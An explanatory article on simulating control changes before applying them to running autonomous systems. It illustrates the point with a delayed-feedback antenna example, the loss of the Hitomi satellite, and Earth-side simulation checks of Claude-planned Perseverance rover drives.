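# Testing control changes in a simulator before applying them to a running autonomous system

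## What it means to test a control change in a simulator first

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each step. Examples include satellites, Mars rovers, traffic signals, driverless cars and some software agents. Many of them run for years, and in that time their operators will want to change how they behave, for instance by adjusting a thruster setting, changing the signal timings at a junction or installing a retrained driving program. Testing such a change in a simulator first means running the altered system in a computer model and changing the real one only if the simulated runs go well.

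Control engineers divide the system into a controller and a plant. The *controller* is the program or rule that turns what the system senses into what it does. (A controller learned from data is also called a *policy*.) The *plant* is the physical or digital system that the controller acts on. The plant's state feeds the controller, and the controller's output feeds the plant, forming a loop that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) shows as a pair of boxes. A change to the controller alters what the plant does next, which alters what the controller senses, and so on. Small edits can therefore have effects that nobody would guess from reading them.

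In a made-up example, a dish antenna must stay pointed at a satellite. Its pointing error at step k is x(k), in degrees. At each step, the controller orders a turn of g times the error. The gain g is the only adjustable parameter. The dish has run for years with g = 0.3, and an engineer proposes g = 1.2 to get it back on target sooner after a gust of wind. This proposal is a *candidate change*, meaning a new controller, parameter setting, plan or command that nobody has yet applied to the running system.

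A *simulator* is a model that predicts how the plant and its surroundings respond to a controller. The engineer's simulator of the dish is one line long:

x(k+1) = x(k) − g·x(k)

With the old gain, each step reduces the error to 0.7 of its previous size. With the new gain, the dish turns slightly too far, so the error changes sign, but it shrinks to 0.2 of its previous size. If the dish starts 1 degree off, the simulator predicts an error of 0.49 degrees after two steps with the old gain and 0.04 degrees with the new one.

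A *digital twin* is a simulator of one particular system, usually kept up to date with data from that system. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition from the US National Academies, which also requires the twin's predictions to inform decisions that act on the physical system. The paper cites an earlier review in which fewer than 10% of digital-twin studies demonstrated any feedback from the simulator to the physical system.

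### From proposal to reversal

The full procedure has six steps: propose, simulate, accept or reject, apply, compare with the prediction, and keep or revert. A *rollout* is one simulated run of a controller from a given starting state. The *simulation check* is the rule that a candidate change goes ahead only if its rollouts meet stated requirements. For the dish, suppose a rollout starts 1 degree off target and lasts ten steps. The error must never exceed 1 degree in either direction and must end below 0.1 degree. In the one-line simulator, a gain of 1.2 easily meets both requirements, so it passes the check.

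The range of conditions simulated matters as much as the requirements. According to *Sandbox-Enabled Digital Twin for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), engineers rarely test controller firmware, the program built into the controlling device, against everything the plant might do. The paper proposes running the unmodified firmware in an emulator connected to a simulated plant, which in its case study is a standard model of a small power grid. Operators of digital twins can replay past incidents, vary the parameters and inject faults.

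The real system may change while candidate actions are being simulated. *Darpan* (2026), a digital-twin framework for applications spread over many networked computers, therefore checks twice. It first runs each candidate in its own isolated copy, starting from the same snapshot. Before the chosen action takes effect, the framework compares it with the current physical state, because a machine may have gone offline or another application may have taken its resources. This second check establishes only that the action is still possible, so the framework still depends on the simulation and on whoever set the objective to determine whether the action is a good idea.

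Two more components operate once the change is live. An *anomaly monitor* is a program that watches the running system and raises an alarm when its behaviour goes outside expected or permitted limits. A *fallback* is a trusted controller or safe action that takes over when the monitor raises an alarm or a check fails. The Simplex architecture, for example, keeps a simple trusted controller ready behind a more complex one. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case in which the fallback took over from a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

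For the dish, the monitor compares the measured error with the simulator's prediction at every step and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 0.5 degrees. The fallback is the old gain.

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built nearly this whole sequence for a robot that handles objects and compared it with installing each new version of a skill immediately. They ran six rounds of upgrades with 15 random seeds. With immediate installation, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With the staged checks, it completed 67.4% of its tasks and had no unsafe activations in any round. Rolling back worked in 79.8% of the cases where a new version drifted after activation. The robot was simulated, so the results don't show how the checks would perform on hardware that differs from its model.

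### Why not try it on the real system

Restoring the old settings cannot always undo the harm from a control change. The satellite Hitomi was lost after a thruster update that nobody had simulated, and by then it could no longer receive its old settings. It may also be too late to act before anything has broken. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule "do not hit the wall", but it cannot brake in time to avoid a crash. They count a state as safe only if the controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. A rollout can show that the car's current state is unsafe because it simulates what happens next, including the crash.

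Trial and error on a live system can also harm people, often people who never agreed to the trial. If a new traffic signal plan blocks an ambulance, the patient may be harmed before the operators find the flaw. In a simulator, they can repeat the same failure many times without hurting anyone.

The remaining advantages are practical. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) notes that simulated experiments are repeatable, while experiments on real robots never quite are, and that many simulated robots can run in parallel and faster than real time. Repeatability lets an engineer test the old and new gains against the same gust. Speed lets the engineer test rare conditions and compare many candidates, though a search over many candidates also turns up some that do well because of the simulator's errors. A simulation can still be too slow for an urgent decision, such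 as when a digital twin takes a minute to evaluate a response that the plant needs within a second.

### What the dish's simulator left out

The simulator assumes that the controller always works from the current error. In the real installation a slow data link feeds the controller, and each reading arrives one step late. The real plant obeys

x(k+1) = x(k) − g·x(k−1)

Suppose the dish has been 1 degree off for two steps, so x(0) = x(−1) = 1, and the engineer then switches to g = 1.2. The monitor's own sensor measures the error without delay. The table gives the pointing error in degrees, rounded to two decimals.

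| Step | Simulator, g = 1.2 | Real dish, g = 1.2 kept | Real dish, back to 0.3 after step 2 | Real dish, g = 0.3 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −1.40 | −1.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.01 | −1.16 | −1.34 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.52 | −0.92 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.91 | −0.52 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.29 | −0.24 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 0.00 | −1.01 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
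| 8 | 0.00 | −2.55 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

At step 1 the dish is almost on target, but the controller still has the old reading of 1 degree, so it commands another turn of 1.2 degrees and the dish swings to −1.4 degrees. The swings keep growing unless someone intervenes.

If the error has the form x(k) = r^k, where r is the factor by which it changes per step, then r² − r + g = 0. The two roots multiply to g. For g above 1/4 they are a complex pair, each of size √g, so the error oscillates. The oscillations shrink when g is below 1, stay the same size when g is exactly 1, and grow when g is above 1. At g = 1.2 they grow by about 10% per step. Positive gains below 1/4 give a smooth decline. The real dish is therefore stable only for g between 0 and 1, while in the simulator the error shrinks for any g between 0 and 2.

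The same equation appears in *PipeMare* (2019), a paper on training neural networks with out-of-date values. It shows that for a delay of any whole number of steps τ, g can be at most 2·sin(π/(4τ+2)). That limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, 0.62 with two and 0.15 with ten. Steven Frank's *Control Theory Tutorial* (2018) shows the continuous version with a gain of 5. The error decays smoothly with no lag, oscillates and dies away with a lag of 0.25 time units, and grows with a lag of 0.33. As in the table, this happens because the system keeps correcting an error it no longer has.

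The simulation check passed a harmful change, which is called a *false acceptance*. The *reality gap* is the difference between what the simulator predicts and what the real system does, here 1.44 degrees by step 2. Some gap is unavoidable because, as Aljalbout and colleagues write, "there are no perfect simulators". Delay is a common source of the gap. Aljalbout and colleagues note that most simulators treat motors as responding instantly, and that real communication links lag and lose data in ways that simulated ones do not.

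They also separate the mismatch in the model from the *performance gap*, the difference between how well a controller does in simulation and in reality. The distinction is useful for the dish because the missing delay is the same at any gain, but hardly matters at g = 0.3. There, the predicted and real errors never differ by more than 0.17 degree, and the real dish settles faster than predicted. Years of records at the old gain would have made the simulator look trustworthy, if slightly pessimistic. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which describes a digital twin for particle accelerators, requires a careful comparison of simulated results with measured beam parameters before the twin may control the machine. That rule is sound, but the dish's simulator would also have passed a comparison made only at the old settings.

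A very similar failure occurred on a large scale in July 2024, with a validator in the simulator's role. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how an update to the company's security software crashed Windows machines. The validator was written for software that supplied 21 input values, but the running software supplied only 20. This made no difference for months, because every test and every earlier update had a wildcard in the 21st field that matched anything, so the software never read that value. On July 19, an update that needed the 21st value passed validation, and the machines that received it tried to read the missing value.

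### Adding the delay to the check

An engineer who only suspects that the link might be slow can still catch the problem by including a delayed plant among the simulated cases. The check then runs g = 1.2 twice, once without delay and once with a delay of one step. The second rollout reaches −1.4 degrees at step 2, which breaks the 1-degree requirement, so the change is never applied to the dish. The old gain passes both cases. Adding the delayed case takes one more line of code and one more run.

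Each case added to the check can block a useful change. Suppose a second, more cautious engineer proposes g = 0.5, and the check now also includes a delay of two steps. In that rollout the dish is still swinging after ten steps, with an error of 0.56 degree, so the check rejects the proposal. On the real dish, whose delay is one step, a gain of 0.5 would have brought the error to zero at step 2, overshot by no more than 0.25 degree, and settled well within the limit. Blocking a harmless change like this is called a *false rejection*. False rejections are easy to overlook because they break nothing, but a system that never accepts a change keeps all its present faults. They may account for part of the 5.5 points of task success that Qin and colleagues gave up for their staged checks.

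Stricter requirements reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections, so no choice of requirements eliminates both while the simulator is wrong. A more accurate simulator can reduce both. For the dish, that means measuring the delay and using the measured value in the model.

### What the monitor can and cannot save

With g = 1.2 running on the dish, the monitor raises an alarm at step 2, when the predicted error is 0.04 and the measured error is −1.4. The fallback then restores g = 0.3. At step 3 the error is −1.34, slightly worse than if g had stayed at 1.2, but it then shrinks at every step and is close to zero by step 8.

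A more sensitive monitor would not have helped. At step 1 the out-of-date reading happens to equal the current one, so the prediction and the real error are both exactly −0.2, and no threshold could detect a difference. A threshold of 0.1 would also raise alarms at the old, harmless gain, where the simulator is off by up to 0.17.

Any monitor that compares behaviour with a prediction has this limitation, because it can raise the alarm only after the first bad steps have happened. Whether that is tolerable depends on the plant. If the dish merely loses its signal for a few steps, the monitor still stops the oscillation from growing, and little harm is done. If the mount hits a metal stop at 1.3 degrees, the alarm comes after the collision. Some monitors, like the F-16's, look ahead and intervene before a limit is broken. They rely on a model to do this, and a model that left out the delay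 would have predicted at step 1 that the dish was about to settle.

### Proof and gradual rollout

Simulation is one of three common ways to gain confidence in a change before everyone depends on it, along with mathematical proof and gradual release on the live system.

A rollout tests one starting state for a limited time, whereas a proof can cover every starting state and all future time. The calculation with r² − r + g = 0 is a small proof of this kind. It determines stability for every positive gain, including gains that are hard to judge from a short simulation. At g = 1.01, for example, the swings grow by half a per cent per step, which over ten steps looks much like holding steady. But a proof applies only to the model it analyses. The same algebra correctly proves that g = 1.2 is stable in the simulator's equation without the delay, yet with the delay the swings grow. *Overview of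 Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) states that a proof of safety carries over to the real system only as far as the model is adequate. Realistic plants are also much harder to prove things about than to simulate.

Some researchers therefore combine the proof with a monitor. They prove that any controller is safe if it stays within certain bounds, and derive from the proof a formula that a computer can evaluate while the system runs. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), the simplest such formula is for a car that chooses its own velocity. It requires the car's position to still be greater than zero after the car has moved at that velocity for a time T. The controller can be a neural network that nobody can analyse, because the formula refers only to its inputs and outputs. A fuller version of the method also checks whether the world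 behaves as modelled. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses it to stop a robot when observations no longer match the model. On the dish, such a monitor would detect the missing delay, but again only after the delay had had an observable effect.

A staged release tests a change on the real system, without a model. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the practice for online services. The new version receives a small share of real traffic for a limited time while the old version runs alongside it, and the release continues only if the two look alike. If the new version fails 20% of requests but receives 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is 1%. Because the new version runs in the real environment, the method catches defects that no test environment contains. An operator with a hundred dishes could switch five of them to g = 1.2 and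 learn about the slow data link within two steps, even if nobody had thought of it beforehand. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases after its own failure.

The five dishes would still swing out to 1.4 degrees, and if they were the ones with metal stops, all five would be damaged. A trial can also pass because nothing disturbs the system during it. On a calm day, a dish that is already on target stays there under either gain, so g = 1.2 seems to work until the first gust. A simulator can produce that gust on demand. Google describes a similar problem in web services, where performance faults tend to appear only under heavy load, so a release at a quiet hour is unlikely to reveal them.

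Many autonomous systems cannot use a gradual rollout. An operator with only one satellite, for example, cannot try a new thruster setting on 5% of a fleet first. Qin and colleagues note that robots have the same problem, because two software versions cannot safely control one arm the way they can share a web service's traffic. They instead use a *shadow run*, in which the new version runs in a parallel simulator while the old one keeps control of the robot. The shadow runs revealed 40% of the regressions that the earlier isolated tests had missed. For the dish, a shadow run would help only if the parallel simulator included the delay.

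## Hitomi, a satellite lost after an unsimulated thruster update

Hitomi was a 2.7-tonne X-ray observatory. The Japanese space agency, JAXA, launched it on February 17, 2016 and lost it on March 26, before regular observations had begun. Japan had spent 31 billion yen on the project, or about $280 million, according to Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite*. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) identifies two separate faults. One made the satellite turn slowly away from the Sun. The other was in a table of thruster settings that JAXA had uploaded four weeks earlier without simulating them. When the satellite fired its thrusters to recover, those settings made it spin until it broke apart.

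Hitomi normally pointed itself with reaction wheels, which are heavy wheels inside the satellite's body. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. Small rocket thrusters took over in an emergency mode called thruster safe hold, the last fallback on board.

### The new thruster table

On February 28, Hitomi extended its optical bench, a 6-metre structure with X-ray detectors at the far end. This moved the satellite's centre of mass and changed its moment of inertia, which determines how strongly a body resists turning. The controller uses both values, so they had to be updated. On February 25, JAXA and the company supporting its operations had decided to update the thruster settings as well, based on the thrust the thrusters had delivered in orbit. The operations plan written before launch did not clearly cover this task, and the two organisations never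 shared details of which values would change, or to what.

The June investigation found that engineers had prepared the new inertia values before launch, but an operator made a mistake when copying numbers by hand from one program into another. This was a simpler error than the one Spaceflight Now had reported in April, that the new settings had not properly accounted for the extended bench.

The numbers form a table with a row for each of four thrusters and a column for each direction of turn, positive and negative, about the axes X, Y and Z. Each entry gives the number of seconds to fire that thruster per unit of turn requested. None of these times should be negative. But the program that calculated the table put a minus sign on the entries for negative turns, and the program that prepared it for upload needed those entries to be positive, so the operator had to remove six minus signs.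 The operator had used both programs before, but never for this job, and did not know about the signs. Both programs were development tools for experts who knew the design, and neither had a manual.

JAXA illustrates the result with a simplified version of the uploaded table:

| | +X | −X | +Y | −Y | +Z | −Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thruster 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Thruster 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
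| Thruster 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Thruster 4 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The correct table is the uploaded table without the minus signs. If the controller requests 100 units of turn in the −Z direction, the correct table gives firing times of 0, 100, 0 and 100 for the four thrusters, so thrusters 2 and 4 fire. The uploaded table gives 0, −100, 0 and −100.

The software's next step was meant to save fuel. If all four thrusters fire for the same time, their turning effects cancel, so the software subtracts the smallest of the four times from each. Here the smallest time is −100, so subtracting it adds 100 to each, and the firing times become 100, 0, 100 and 0. Thrusters 1 and 3 now fire, which is the combination the table lists for a turn in the +Z direction.

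The same happened on the other two axes, so every request for a negative turn produced a positive one. If the satellite was already turning in the positive direction, the controller would request a negative turn to stop it, and the thrusters would speed it up instead. In the dish antenna's equation, this would change the minus sign before g to a plus, so the error would grow at every step for any positive gain. Requests for positive turns still worked, so testing only those would not have revealed the fault.

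### A simulation that nobody ran

The operations team had a simulator for checking new attitude settings. Before launch, engineers had verified in simulation the thruster settings for the folded bench and for the extended bench at the end of the satellite's life. They had not prepared the settings for the period just after extension, because these depended on a tank pressure that they could measure only in orbit.

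While preparing the upload, one employee of the support company orally asked another to run the simulator. According to the Japanese edition of JAXA (2016), the employee did not make clear that the run was needed because the thruster settings had changed. The company never simulated the new settings, and nobody asked to see a result. Its staff were overloaded that day, partly because of the unplanned task. JAXA then ordered the upload without checking whether the preparations were complete.

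Neither organisation had a rule that made the upload wait for a confirmed simulation result, so it went ahead without a simulation just as it would have after a successful one. Elizabeth Tasker, a JAXA researcher, writes in Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* that a simulation could have caught the error, but no check was in place to confirm that anyone had run one. By contrast, NASA routinely checks the Perseverance rover's drive commands on Earth before transmitting them. JAXA itself regards the missing safeguard as the real problem, since designers of satellite operations normally assume that people will make mistakes.

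### Why 27 days of normal operation revealed nothing

The faulty thruster table was on board from February 28 to March 26. During that time it went unused, because the wheels pointed the satellite and magnetic coils kept the wheels from spinning too fast. The satellite seemed to work well for almost four weeks with a fallback that would destroy it. This is more worrying than the sequence Tasker's article could give the impression of, in which controllers sent the bad instructions after the satellite was already in trouble.

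JAXA had been extending the satellite's independence in stages. Operators first carried out each turn entirely within one radio contact. Later they let a turn finish out of contact and checked it at the next pass, and then they let stored commands start turns out of contact too. The success of these stages was reasonable evidence that the wheels and pointing software could cope, but it provided no evidence about the thruster table.

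The same problem affects any control setting that a system uses only in an emergency. A longer record of normal operation makes operators more confident but doesn't test the setting. A monitor has nothing abnormal to detect, and a staged release or a shadow run will usually miss the fault. By the time the system needs the setting, the main controller has already failed, and there may be no second fallback. To find such a fault in advance, engineers have to create the emergency conditions, either in a simulator or in a deliberate test on the real system. Short test firings in both directions about each axis would probably have exposed the reversed signs on Hitomi, though they would have used some fuel and carried some risk.

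### March 26, step by step

Hitomi's software determined the satellite's orientation using two instruments. A gyroscope unit measured how fast the satellite was turning, but with a slight offset that would add up over time. A star tracker measured the orientation directly from the positions of stars. By comparing the two, the software estimated the gyroscope's offset and corrected for it.

At about 3:01 a.m. Japanese time, the satellite began turning from the Crab Nebula towards a distant galaxy. Its last contact with the Japanese ground station ended at 3:13, before the turn was complete. The Earth then blocked the star tracker's view until about 4:00.

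JAXA reconstructed the next few minutes from later data. At 4:10 the star tracker locked on, and the software began a new estimate of the gyroscope's offset. The designers had made the estimate react strongly to the first readings so that observations could start sooner. The estimate jumped to a high value, as it had after earlier turns, and further tracker readings should have brought it down quickly. But the tracker lost its lock almost at once because its brightness threshold, still at the launch setting, left too few usable stars in that part of the sky. JAXA had planned to adjust the threshold after March 26.

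The estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour. This false correction led the software to calculate that the satellite was turning when it was not. To counter that rotation, the wheels set the satellite turning at about 22 degrees per hour.

By 4:14 the tracker had locked on again and was giving the correct direction, but the software ignored it. The software was set to use its own running estimate whenever the two differed by more than 1 degree, because the tracker sometimes produced brief errors and the gyroscopes normally drifted very little. At 21.7 degrees per hour, the gap reaches 1 degree in less than three minutes.

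The satellite kept turning for almost six hours. It passed over a ground station in Spain at 5:49 and 7:31 and one in Australia at 9:52. Its data showed abnormal temperatures and, in sunlight, reduced power, but since March 17 JAXA had used its overseas contacts only to measure the satellite's distance, and nobody was watching the data as they arrived. By the last contact, the solar panels faced about 123 degrees away from the Sun, so sunlight was falling on their backs.

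Meanwhile, the wheels were accumulating angular momentum, a measure of their spin. The magnetic coils normally removed the excess by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, but they depended on the same false estimate of orientation and no longer worked properly. At the last contact, the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds, close to their limit of 120.

That contact ended at 10:04. JAXA estimates that the wheels reached their limit between 10:06 and 10:10, when the satellite switched to thruster safe hold. The thrusters should have stopped any fast rotation and left the satellite spinning slowly with its solar panels facing the Sun. With the uploaded table, they made it spin faster and faster. By about 10:37, it was breaking up. JAXA calculates that the solar panels would break off at about 150 degrees per second and the optical bench at 90 to 125, depending on the axis. Both probably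 separated from the body. The US military tracked 11 objects, and a Japanese observatory found the largest one turning once every 5.2 seconds. JAXA gave up trying to recover the satellite on April 28.

### Why the monitor missed the rotation

Hitomi had an anomaly monitor that was supposed to put the satellite into a safe mode if the Sun moved more than 30 degrees from the direction the solar panels faced. But the monitor calculated the Sun's direction from the controller's estimate of the satellite's orientation, so it had the same error as the controller.

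A simplified calculation shows why the monitor could never have raised the alarm. Suppose the panels start facing the Sun. Let θ be their true angle from the Sun and e the error in the estimate, so the estimated angle is θ − e. The controller turns the satellite to keep the estimated angle at zero, which makes θ equal to e. The true angle therefore grows with e, at 21.7 degrees per hour. The monitor checks only θ − e, which stays at zero as long as the controller works correctly.

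An independent sensor would have measured θ itself, which on this calculation passes 30 degrees after about 83 minutes. Hitomi carried a suitable Sun sensor, but the designers had excluded it from the monitor. The sensor was accurate over a range of only 20 degrees, narrower than the normal range of 30, so they feared that it would put the satellite into safe mode unnecessarily and lose observing time.

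The designers considered an alarm that would go off when the Sun left the wider 41-degree field in which the sensor could detect it at all. This alarm would not have gone off anywhere in the normal range, which largely answers the concern about lost observing time. On the same rough calculation, it would have gone off at about 6:00, about four hours before the thrusters fired. The designers also considered an alarm for when the software stopped using star-tracker data. They adopted neither alarm and decided instead to have the satellite report to the ground how many consecutive tracker updates it had missed. Nobody gave the operators specific instructions for responding to that number.

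An earlier alarm would probably have saved the satellite. According to JAXA, it would have triggered a safe mode that still used the wheels and switched to a backup processor, which would have cleared the false estimate. The coils could then have removed the excess momentum, and the thrusters would have stayed off. But the faulty table would still have been on board and could have caused a failure in a later emergency.

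The alarm that finally worked monitored the momentum of the reaction wheels, so it did not depend on the estimated orientation. But it went off almost six hours after the rotation began, and the satellite responded by switching directly to its thrusters.

### Would a simulation have caught it?

JAXA later simulated each stage of the accident. When engineers fed the star tracker's mode changes into the flight software, the offset estimate stuck at a high value, as it had in orbit. A second simulation produced almost the same momentum build-up as the satellite's data showed. In a third, which used the faulty thruster settings, the simulated satellite spun faster until it reached the speed at which its panels would break off.

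This is good evidence that a simulation before the upload would have revealed the danger. JAXA could not check the third simulation against data from the satellite, because it had lost contact by then, but telescope observations of the debris suggest a spin rate of the same order of magnitude. The simulation did not need to be very accurate, because even a fairly crude simulator can show a satellite spinning faster when it should be slowing down.

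To reveal the fault in the table, a simulation in February would still have had to use the thrusters and request turns in both directions. A run that covered only ordinary pointing with the wheels would not have revealed it. JAXA's engineers knew by June which emergency to reproduce, but they did not know this in February. Still, the simulations before launch had included the thruster settings, so a February run would probably have included them too.

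The star-tracker fault would have been much harder to catch in a simulator. Someone would have had to think of the tracker losing its lock just after a new estimate had begun, an event that JAXA says its planning overlooked. There was a partial warning, though, because a subcommittee noticed during the design reviews that the estimate became large. Later discussions concluded that no adjustment was necessary.

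### What JAXA changed

JAXA used the technical causes of the loss to draw up rules for its other missions. A satellite should not keep rejecting its star tracker's data for long periods when the tracker and the software disagree. If tracker data are unavailable, the monitor should use actual measurements, such as the Sun sensor's output or the power from the solar panels, to determine whether to enter safe mode. Engineers who change attitude settings in orbit should normally use values verified before launch. If they can't, they must test the new values in a simulator or by similar means before sending them. This last rule would have applied to Hitomi's thruster table, because the table depended on measurements made in orbit.

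JAXA then looked for similar weaknesses in the missions it was developing. For SLATS, a test satellite for very low orbits, engineers were already working on a way to find the Sun from the power its solar panels produced. The agency also decided to examine the operations plan for its Mercury orbiter in detail, because that spacecraft's critical operations would not begin until eight years after launch.

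Other reforms dealt with management. Hitomi's requirements had described good observing conditions at length and safety only briefly. Its project managers had also been responsible for its scientific results, so JAXA assigned those two jobs to different people. It also decided to define its contractors' responsibilities more clearly, keep fuller records of checks and require independent verification of software. Scientific American reported that three senior officials, including JAXA's president, took a 10% pay cut for four months.

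The successor satellite, XRISM, launched in September 2023. According to *Status of x-ray imaging and spectroscopy mission (XRISM)*, the developers reviewed all the designs inherited from Hitomi, improved the hardware and software for attitude control, and increased the number of star sensors from two to three. The performance of XRISM's wide-field camera, described in *In-orbit Performance of the Soft X-ray Imaging Telescope Xtend aboard XRISM* (2025), is encouraging for the new design as a whole, but it provides little evidence about any settings that the satellite would use only in an emergency.

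## AI-planned drives of the Perseverance rover checked on Earth

On December 8 and 10, 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along the rim of Jezero Crater on Mars. Anthropic's AI model Claude had planned most of both routes. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover for NASA, ran Claude's commands through a simulator before transmitting them. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world.

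Nobody can steer a Mars rover live because a radio signal takes between about 4 and 24 minutes to arrive (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). The team instead sends a plan and learns later how the drive went. The plan consists mainly of waypoints, fixed places where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Between waypoints, the rover's self-driving program, AutoNav, chooses the exact path. The candidate change is therefore the plan, while the onboard controller stays the same.

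### How Claude planned the route

JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then used images from HiRISE, a camera orbiting Mars, and slope data from elevation models to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a text format from an earlier generation of Mars rovers.

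NASA describes a map of the December 10 route with seven waypoints, about one every 35 metres. Human planners usually place waypoints up to 100 metres apart. The AI-planned drives were not unusually long for Perseverance, which had covered 411.7 metres in a single day that June, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025).

NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that human drivers planned the first short stretch on December 10, using the rover's own pictures of the ground ahead. JPL's announcement therefore overstates the AI's role when it says that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) explains that people on the mission typically plan up to the first 30 metres of a drive and leave the rest to AutoNav.

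### What the simulator checks

JPL says its engineers processed the commands through a digital twin of the rover, "verifying over 500,000 telemetry variables". Telemetry is the data a spacecraft sends home about itself, such as temperatures and battery charge. The virtual rover carries out the commands and produces simulated readings, which the engineers can check for signs of trouble. JPL says the purpose was to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route.

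Neither announcement lists the variables or the limits they had to meet. The figure of 500,000 measures how much detail the simulation tracks, not how many different drives it tries.

The announcements don't name the programs behind the digital twin either, but JPL's technical documents describe two kinds of simulation. One tests the commands against the rover's software. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called SSim, which is based on modules of the flight software. It starts from the rover's latest telemetry, simulates the planned activities and produces output in the same form as the rover's. It also has to simulate rescheduling, because since October 2023 the rover has normally set its own timetable within limits set in the plan.

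A flexible timetable means that a day on Mars can unfold in many ways. JPL's engineers originally expected to simulate all of them but settled for simulating the most likely one and reacting to real problems, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). Rules about heating, timing and which activities may overlap reduce the risk of this approach by eliminating most of the alternatives. The team also has only limited time to prepare a plan for a single Martian day, less than six hours on average.

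SSim has known inaccuracies. Activities on Mars don't take exactly as long as predicted, so the real rover reschedules at different moments from the simulated one. SSim also has to rely on predicted temperatures and battery charge. Hazelrig and colleagues say that the mission uses three power models that engineers have never reconciled, and that the one used for planning is too cautious. It would keep producing false rejections if operators didn't mark some activities as optional, which excludes their energy use from the model. The rover often has enough energy for these activities anyway.

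The other kind of simulation predicts how the rover will move over the ground. Where the rover has photographed the terrain, planners build a 3D model from the photos and simulate the drive on it. *MLNav* (2022), a paper on improving the rover's navigation with machine learning, describes a JPL software library that has simulated terrain for several Mars missions. The library calculates how the rover settles on uneven ground, which determines its tilt, and how much its wheels slip, which affects where the rover ends up.

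In March 2022, a tool for simulating command sequences broke down, and the team withheld that day's drive. Rankin and colleagues include what seems to be the same fault in their list of lessons. The plan contained so many drive commands that the tool exceeded a file-size limit. Losing a day of driving was minor compared with the loss of Hitomi, whose operators had uploaded settings without a simulation result. The team's workaround weakened the check, though, because the tool no longer modelled every drive command.

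### The change that the engineers made

Human engineers reviewed the plan after the simulation and, according to Anthropic, made only minor changes. In Anthropic's one example, they split the route more precisely than Claude had at a narrow corridor between sand ripples. They had ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, that showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did. JPL says the AI used the same imagery as human planners, but that can't be true of everything the reviewers used.

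A simulator would probably not have shown the need for this change. Its predictions depend on the terrain data it is given, and beyond the range of the rover's cameras that data has to come from orbital maps, in which each pixel typically covers 30 to 60 centimetres. If a ripple is too blurred for Claude to plan around, it is likely to be just as blurred in the simulator, so the virtual rover will drive across it without difficulty, and more telemetry variables would not help.

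It isn't clear that Claude's original route would have caused any harm. During a long drive in 2022, AutoNav either avoided small ripples or crossed them with hardly any wheel slip. But rover planners have good reason to be careful with sand. The Spirit rover got stuck in soft sand in 2009, and months of effort failed to free it, according to Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain*.

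The table shows which part of the process could catch which error, judging from JPL's descriptions of its tools.

| Error in the plan | Simulator | Human reviewers | Rover on Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command that the flight software cannot carry out | Can find it by running the software | Check the simulated output | Fault response, after the command has arrived |
| Route over a steep slope | Can find it if the elevation data show the slope | Can compare the route with slope maps | AutoNav steers around it |
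| Rock too small to see from orbit | Misses it outside the photographed area | Miss it outside the photographed area | AutoNav steers around it |
| Soft sand | Depends on what the terrain model assumes | Can recognise likely sand traps and mark them | AutoNav detects shape, not softness |

Soft sand is the hazard that the checks cover least well. Only the reviewers can identify it with any confidence, and they need good ground-level images to do so. If Claude takes over more of the planning, the review of those images would be a poor place to save time. Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate using Claude will halve route-planning time.

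### What protects the rover after transmission

AutoNav photographs the ground with a pair of cameras and builds a height map from the images. It then compares possible paths and steers around rocks and steep patches (Brown, 2026, *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars*). It works while the rover is moving, so it can deal with obstacles that nobody on Earth has seen. Because it cannot recognise soft sand, planners also draw "keep-in zones", which its paths must stay inside, and "keep-out zones", which they must avoid.

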